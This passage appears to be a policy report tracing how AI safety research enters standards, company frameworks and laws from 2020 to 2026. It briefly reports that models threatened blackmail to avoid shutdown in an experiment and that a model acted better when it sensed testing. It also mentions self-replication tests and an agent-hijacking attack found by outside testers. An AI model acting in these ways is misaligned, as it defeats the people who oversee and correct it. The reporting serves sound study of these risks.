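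Stage 2 turns this into measurable requirements for the model. The model must place each person within 5 pixels of their true position and detect whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also work in all the lighting conditions the car will meet and for people in any pose. Domain experts then review these requirements, or simulate a detector that only just meets them to check whether the car would be safe.

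Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what engineers can specify, and the figure of 0.93 shows why it matters. Suppose the car fails to brake only if the detector misses a person in five pictures in a row. If 7 in 100 detections fail independently, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000. But a person in deep shadow is still in shadow in the next picture. If one miss is nearly always followed by another, the chance could be close to 7 in 100, and the model would still meet its requirement.

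In stage 3, the developers specify and collect the data. The photographs should come from a camera mounted where the car's camera will be, and should include sunshine, cloud, headlights and street lighting. The labels have to mark the part of each pedestrian closest to the road. The data can rarely cover every case. For a model that reads road signs, 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Some scenes, such as a child running in front of a fast car, can't be photographed safely. The developers have to record such gaps and justify them.

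They divide the data into three sets: one for building the model, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification. Another team collects the verification data and looks for realistic conditions in which the model might fail, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. The developers never see this set, because they could train a model to pass those tests without fixing the underlying weakness.

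In stage 4, the developers train several candidate models, log their decisions and choose the one that best balances the requirements. If a model does badly in bright sunlight, for example, they may go back to stage 3 and collect more photographs taken in sunlight.

Stage 5 tests the chosen model on the hidden data, one requirement at a time. Suppose the verification set has 2,000 photographs with a pedestrian in them, 200 of which show a low sun.

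| Photographs | Number | Pedestrian detected | Rate | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | 93% |
| Low sun | 200 | 170 | 85% | 93% |
| Other light | 1,800 | 1,730 | 96% | 93% |

The model passes on the total but fails the requirement on lighting. The developers can't argue that the good result makes up for the bad one, because the safety case contains a separate claim for each requirement. They have to improve the model, or change the stage 1 requirements so that the car does not rely on this camera when the sun is low.

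In stage 6, engineers install the model in the car and test them together. Some requirements only make sense at this stage. For example, an accurate detector is useless if the car's computer takes too long to run it.

The procedure makes a weak argument easier to find but does not establish that 0.93 is good enough, and nobody has compared the accident rates of products made with and without it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes the most detailed public application of AMLAS, to a research system for emergency braking called SMIRK. AMLAS calls for 34 separate pieces of safety evidence, and the paper follows it from start to finish. This shows that engineers outside York could use the guidance, but not that a carmaker or regulator relies on it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists AMLAS beside guidance from Europe's aviation regulator and a French certification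 scheme, so at least researchers had begun to treat it as comparable to official documents.

Much of AMLAS applies equally to medicine. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting kidney injury, trained on data from a group of patients that was 93.6 per cent male. A written requirement for balanced data would have exposed the imbalance before training. They also cite a study of eye scans in which better labels cut a model's errors by 30 per cent. To produce those labels, three specialists voted on each one, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on an answer.

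Medical journals have a more direct influence than most academic venues. In 2020 *Nature Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet Digital Health* published CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting clinical trials of AI. AMLAS recommends using the checklist alongside its own procedure. Editors can refuse a trial report that does not follow the checklist, but they have no control over products whose makers never publish a trial.

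### How research enters a standard

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told campaigners for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a standards committee often starts without a draft and asks its members for contributions. He was explaining why large companies do well, since they can submit their internal policies. A university with a finished method has the same advantage. AMLAS uses the word "shall" for its required steps, as standards do.

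UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, is the clearest example of academic authorship. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the writing of the first draft, working with colleagues at Edge Case Research, a company he had co-founded. They described their approach at WAISE in 2019. UL, a safety testing and standards organisation, put the draft to a panel that included companies and other interested groups, and issued the standard in April 2020. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and an independent assessment, and it lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address. The standard is voluntary and does not set a maximum crash rate or require a particular notation.

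The workshop paper probably had little influence on UL's decision, since Koopman was already writing the draft. It mattered more that Koopman, a professor with a long record in vehicle software, could give the panel a nearly complete text.

International committees were slower. In 2021, *AI at work* described ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, as under development. The committee published it in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, engineers can use additional methods to make up for the shortcomings of the second, and there is no known way to assure the third. A pedestrian detector would almost certainly not belong to the first class. TR 5469 contains no requirements because it is a technical report.

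ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence. Simon Burton, who led the ISO group behind it, had worked at Bosch and later became a professor at York. In 2020 he and several York researchers had published a journal article on the semantic gap. York's work may have influenced ISO's choice of an assurance argument, but so may ISO 26262, which already called for carmakers to produce a safety case. The committee's working papers would show which did, but outsiders cannot read them.

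| Document | First issued | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | 2020 | Safety case for self-driving vehicles | Voluntary standard |
| EASA concept paper | 2021 | Machine learning in aviation | Regulator's guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | How an organisation manages AI | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | AI and functional safety | Report without requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification |

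In aviation, the regulator acted first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company, studied how to certify neural networks and published a report in 2020 that drew on academic theory about how well a model will perform on new data. EASA followed with a concept paper in 2021, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* calls the agency's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which the AI only assists a person. Since 2019, a joint group from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE has also been writing a standard for developing and certifying machine learning in aircraft. EASA's approach let manufacturers begin with the least dangerous uses but left the harder questions unresolved.

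### JTC 21 and the late European standards

A presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act depends on harmonised standards, not on these documents. A committee called JTC 21 is writing those standards. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, set it up in June 2021. The European Commission asked them for the standards in May 2023 and revised its request in 2025. The subjects include risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

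American technology companies pressed JTC 21 to use an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, according to an expert on both the ISO/IEC committee and JTC 21 whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed. A Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC 42001 and the matching project in JTC 21. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The two also define risk differently. Under the ISO definition, a company considers risks to itself, and critics feared that it could balance people's rights against its profits. JTC 21's members eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and keep what fitted. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

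The European Commission agreed with the critics and ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed every draft from JTC 21. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gave other reasons for the delay. He wrote that the subject is complex, some of the Act's requirements are new to international standards, and JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standards work, so consensus takes time. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up the work. Normally, national members and the public comment on a draft in a stage called the Enquiry, the committee revises it, and the members then vote on it. Under the new rule, a draft that does well enough in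 the Enquiry skips the final vote, and the committee leaves the comments for the next version. They called this "exceptional and temporary".

They also planned to give the most delayed drafts to a smaller group of writers. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their objection is strong, because broad agreement is the main reason to leave these decisions to a committee.

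| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for the standards |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | A law postponing the high-risk duties enters into force |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces its official citation of EN 18286 |
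| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed uses, such as recruitment and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* gives the adoption date, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* gives the announcement date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the postponement. The postponement gave companies sixteen more months for the listed uses and twelve more for products, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

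CEN and CENELEC adopted their first standard just over three years after the Commission's request, which is about normal. Legislators had left too little time, because the first duties were due in August 2026, only two years after the Act entered into force. Standards seldom cause a law to change, but the lack of them helped cause this postponement.

EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Article 17 requires a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. The standard gives no such presumption for Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where engineers most need a test for what counts as "appropriate".

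### Who writes the European standards

JTC 21's members promise not to reveal who else takes part, and CEN and CENELEC publish no list. So Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who claimed to take part or whom others named as participants.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
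| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. The method has limits. The Commission put the true membership at more than 200, and some people may exaggerate their role online or leave it out.

The European Commission answered with a survey from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The figures need not conflict, because counting consultants as independent would put 89 of the campaigners' 143 people, or 62 per cent, outside industry. But some consultants work for technology companies and don't have to name their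 clients. Outsiders cannot check how the survey classified consultants, because CEN and CENELEC keep the results on a platform that requires a login.

Academics hold about a fifth of the seats on the British AI committee and 18 per cent on the French one, while civil society holds two of 89 and 4 per cent respectively. The time members can give may matter more than the number of seats. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Large companies can pay staff to do this and can join the national bodies of several countries at once. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who raised the same point and turned out to have the same manager. A professor usually has to fit committee work around teaching, and it counts much less towards promotion than a journal article does.

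The European Commission defends industry's role by arguing that usable technical standards need input from the people who build the systems, who are also the standards' main users. If JTC 21 applied the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, it would have to exclude every company that sells AI. Companies do not hold all the important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund both, as well as consumer and environmental groups. Anyone can comment on a draft during the Enquiry, and the Commission decides whether a finished standard gets legal effect.

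The ruling on ISO/IEC 42001 supports this defence, since large companies wanted that standard and did not get it. The outcome also depended heavily on officials who were willing to object. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, thinks standards tend to describe a process, which makes it harder to enforce a result. Shrishak made the same point about bias, arguing that a company could complete every required step and still sell a system that discriminates. The Commission partly addresses this in its review criteria by asking for reproducible tests and requirements on the product itself.

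The secrecy is harder to defend. An engineer can read AMLAS free of charge, see who wrote it and follow its references. Outsiders can review a draft standard only during the Enquiry, even though it may become part of EU law, and CEN and CENELEC do not name the people who wrote it. The European Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that publishing the committee's preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and opened an inquiry in September 2025. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to get the standards organisations to work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026), more than a month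 after EN 18286 took legal effect.

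## AI companies write their own safety rules and reports, 2022 to 2026

While European committees were still drafting standards, the companies that build the most capable AI models were writing their own safety documents. In April 2022 OpenAI published a system card, a report on a new model's risks and tests, for its image generator DALL·E 2. It published a longer one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then added safety frameworks, in which each company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. These documents don't go through journal review or a committee vote. Companies normally publish a system card on the day they release the model, after they have already decided to release it.

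### A preprint on extreme risks

Both kinds of document rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 preprint by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, made the general case for these evaluations. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic, four at universities and four at non-profit organisations.

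"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It urged developers to assess whether a model could cause such harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon, and whether it tended to do so. It recommended treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals itself. Google DeepMind was developing one test, a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. A model that often wins may also be good at manipulating people.

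This kind of testing began before the preprint. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether they could spread to other computers and acquire resources. OpenAI and its outside testers had checked whether GPT-4 could help with hacking or buy certain chemicals. Shevlane and colleagues gave this work a common vocabulary and a role in company decisions.

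Shevlane and colleagues also acknowledged the limits of testing. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, greatly improved its performance, and a dangerous ability could stay hidden in the same way. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. They suggested keeping some tests private, for the same reason that developers do not see the verification data under AMLAS. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the usual scientific expectation that others can repeat an experiment.

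### From advice to company policy

Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to write internal policies for running the tests, reporting the results and responding to them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy four months later, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The three companies use different names for their thresholds, but all call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous capability.

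The preprint came before the policies, and they match its advice. But all three companies employed some of its authors, so the preprint's influence is hard to separate from theirs. These employees may have written down what their companies were already planning. Either way, no conference or journal was involved.

The preprint also recommended compulsory outside audits, which the companies did not adopt. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who had promoted voluntary policies, describes the hope that they would become a "floor" for regulation if politicians acted, and might be the best available option if politicians did not. The hope about regulation was partly met, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

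Anthropic's first review of its own compliance, in October 2024, illustrates how such a policy works without an outside enforcer. Anthropic listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests named in the policy, left basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting out of some tests, and failed to establish a promised safety margin in one area. It judged the risk to be minimal in every case. Few companies volunteer such information. But Anthropic dealt with three of the four shortfalls by changing the policy, such as by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The omission of chain-of-thought prompting was more worrying than the three-day delay, because Shevlane and colleagues had used that technique to explain how testers can overlook an ability.

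### How one threshold works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work, and automated research. The rules on automated AI research go through these steps:

| Step | Automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Capability | Doing the work of AI researchers and engineers |
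| Threshold | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| Test | No fixed test; staff assess the evidence and explain their conclusion in a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safeguards that Anthropic plans | Logs of all critical development work, checks on the model's behaviour, research on security, and an outside review of the Risk Report |
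| Safeguards it recommends to the whole industry | A strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious insiders could use a model to cause a catastrophe |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |

The second half of the threshold concerns a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their computing power and their efficiency in using it, for a 9-fold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the actual rate with the rate it would expect and with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

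Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, it does not count as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research while something else slows it down. For example, a chip shortage might cut the yearly gain from 9-fold to 3-fold, and AI tools might bring it back up to 9-fold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, but the threshold would still not be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that progress might then continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that a chip shortage could keep a very capable model below it.

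In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated research in the policy then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, then examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of that month and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought that one part of the evidence, a survey of how staff used the models, was weak evidence about the risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging such things accurately. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage.

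This is much like a critical referee's report at a journal, except that METR could not reject the Risk Report, and the models were already on sale when METR published its review in May. Readers could not check the original evidence either. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the Risk Report depended substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own test suites, its monitoring for signs of faster progress and the survey.

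### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

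In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have good safeguards and its own are worse.

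Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the change. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it added a note that it remained free to do so. In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Under the old policy, outsiders would have known in advance, at least in outline, when to expect a pause, but now they mostly have to wait for an announcement.

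In return, Anthropic promised to publish more information, through the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap sets dated goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not firm commitments. One was to find ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic itself designed the comparison and judged whether it had met the goal.

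### What a reader of a system card can check

Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that the model often noticed when researchers were testing it and then behaved unusually well. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model said it was being tested or refused to continue in about 13 per cent of one set of tests.

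A model may also notice a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's researchers looked at the model's internal activity. They found patterns related to fake or suspicious content that grew stronger during training. When they suppressed these patterns, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it behaved worse. It still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of the tests explained some but not all of the improvement, and wrote that it could not rule out that this awareness contributed to the model's low rates of deception.

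Outsiders could confirm some of this. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, also tested the model and found that it was better than its predecessors at recognising tests. Anyone with an account could try similar prompts. But suppressing a pattern inside the network requires the model's weights, the numbers set in training, which Anthropic keeps secret. Readers have to trust the company about that experiment, which matters most for interpreting the others, and cannot know which other experiments it ran but did not report.

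The quality of such tests is another problem. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute criticised many studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers or users. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute said researchers relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and exaggerated what their results meant. In one well-known experiment by Anthropic, models threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair to stop him from shutting them down. The researchers had deliberately closed off the models' other options. They defended this as a way to find out what a model might do in the worst case, which is reasonable, but much of the press coverage left out how they set up the experiment.

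### Company websites and permission to publish

The companies publish much of their other safety research on their own websites. Since December 2021, Anthropic's staff have described their attempts to understand the inside of language models on Transformer Circuits, the company's best-known outlet. It took its format from *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal that had stopped publishing earlier that year. Chris Olah, a founder of *Distill*, had moved to Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers invited outsiders to comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and published the comments with the article, along with some replications. Published comments can be more useful than a referee's report, which readers seldom see, but the authors choose who comments and nobody can reject the article.

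Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates how much of the companies' published work is about safety. He collected 59 items from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 from Google DeepMind's index of papers, up to 2025, and used a language model to classify each item as safety or non-safety by its title. The estimated safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

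The result for Anthropic may be wrong because, as a reader pointed out, Finke missed the company's separate alignment blog, which contains many of its safety articles. Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of work on science, which lowers its share. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. Another reader objected that companies publish little of their work on the most capable models, so no count of public articles could show how much of that work is about safety.

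Managers also influence what staff may publish, as Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru showed in 2020. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategic. The company replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Finke later wrote that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to release economic research about AI's harmful effects. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. These reports relied largely on unnamed staff, and the one about OpenAI did not concern safety research, but they suggest that companies select which of their researchers' findings to publish.

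### The argument over company control

One reason to let companies lead is their access to the model, which exists only on their computers before release. Their researchers also know how they trained it. Shevlane and colleagues, some of them from universities, wrote that there was no substitute for internal evaluation. Testing large models also takes computing power that few universities can afford. Companies can also act faster than standards committees. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some secrecy also protects the public, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build one.

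In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company with good safety practices pushes its competitors to copy them. He asks new recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. The quick spread of safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024 fits his account, but competition was also Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field.

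The main objection is that executives who gain from a release have a conflict of interest when they write the threshold, supervise the tests and decide whether the result is good enough. Under Anthropic's policy, they also have a large say in whether outsiders review a Risk Report. An outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and if the public version of the report omits important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors, has also been able to demand one. A report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the risk anyway needs approval from both the trust and the board.

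Competitors can check each other to some extent, since they have the skill and the motive to find faults. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarised. Anthropic found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well when testers tried to get past their training. But these models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release, and two companies with similar interests may overlook the same problems.

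### Researchers without an invitation

Most academics have to study these models as customers do, by sending prompts and reading the answers. Science|Business reported in 2023 on an Oxford study that found researchers were dropping projects because they could not get enough access. Companies cited commercial confidentiality and safety as reasons for limiting access. Ben Bucknall, who co-wrote the study, said that research access received less attention than safety testing by or for the companies.

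Researchers who test a model's safeguards also take a legal risk. They may have to break the terms of service by asking for forbidden material, and the company can then close their accounts or sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Such promises were already common in computer security. By October 2026, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter calling for wide access to models, independent assessments and protection from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

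### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evaluators, organisations that test a model for or alongside its developer, get more access than this, but they have to negotiate the terms. The early arrangements were loose. After its work on GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center wrote that it would need to test the final version and do further training of its own to reach a reliable judgement. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a later statement that the group had run only informal pilots with companies, without formal agreements.

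Access improved over the next few years. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key staff. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's own staff had not found this, which is a good argument for outside testing.

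In September 2026 Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. But Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish (carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text. Removing such information can hide risks, because a fact about how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk.

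Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Apollo's come from the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

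| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company computers and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI chooses which staff they can talk to |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models | Anything it considers infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
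| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What staff tell the evaluators | No separate condition announced | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Right to object | METR can state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified | Apollo can explain how removals and refusals limit its conclusions |

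METR has clearly better terms. Thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones was harsher and argued that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control over its scope. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI said the access would help evaluators find failures that its own staff had not anticipated. One of the four, Goodfire, is partly a supplier to OpenAI as well as its assessor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

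Anthropic does not offer its good terms to every reviewer either. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the sections on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners' powers come from law, so a bank cannot choose its examiners, negotiate what they may see or end the arrangement. METR and Apollo Research depend on agreements that the companies can decline to renew, which gives them a reason to word criticism carefully. In his November essay, Amodei himself proposed that legislation require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators.

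## How research reaches governments and laws, 2023 to 2026

Amodei's call for compulsory audits came after the first laws on the most capable AI models. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Research reached these governments when academics helped draft the rules, when expert panels summarised the evidence for officials, and when companies, universities and campaigners cited papers in comments on proposed rules.

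### Academics who drafted the rules

The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots. A code of practice explains how a company can meet them until harmonised standards exist. In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the code. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal led the group on technical safeguards, and Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on risk assessment. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment on three drafts, and developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The final code came out in July 2025, about two months late.

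Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties, and the others have to show this another way. Most of the large developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large AI developers to write safety protocols, report incidents and pay for yearly outside audits. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a working group. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers and encourage outside evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. In July he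 amended it to require developers to publish safety documents and report incidents, crediting the working group, and Newsom later signed the bill.

The working group clearly influenced SB 53, since its report came first and Wiener acknowledged it. But Wiener had proposed much the same duties a year earlier, so he did not need the academics for the ideas. The academics gave a governor who had vetoed the first bill a reason to sign the second. They may also have influenced which duties survived, since SB 53 dropped the requirement for outside audits.

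The same few researchers contributed to several of these documents. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who led the Foundation Model Transparency Index, was a vice-chair of the EU's group on transparency and copyright and a lead writer of the California report. He also helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired. Five of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs of the EU code helped write that report. This overlap helps explain why rules on two continents resemble each other, but it also means a mistake or blind spot in this small group could affect several governments.

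Governments have also hired researchers. In 2023 Britain recruited Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, as research director of the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, who had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, became head of AI safety at the US government's institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

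These appointments brought knowledge into government faster than journals could. They also make influence harder to trace, because Christiano and Irving did much of their best-known research at companies.

### What the laws copied

The wording of the laws is better evidence than the careers of the people who drafted them. The table compares the main duties in SB 53 and in the safety and security chapter of the EU code with earlier company documents and research.

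| Duty | Earlier versions | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Company frameworks since 2023; the preprint *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Publish one and follow it | Write one, follow it and give it to the AI Office |
| Report on each new model | Model cards, from a 2018 preprint; company system cards since 2022 | Publish a report at release | Give the AI Office a report at release |
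| Outside evaluation | Voluntary agreements with evaluators; the same preprint recommended compulsory audits | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Required, with exceptions |
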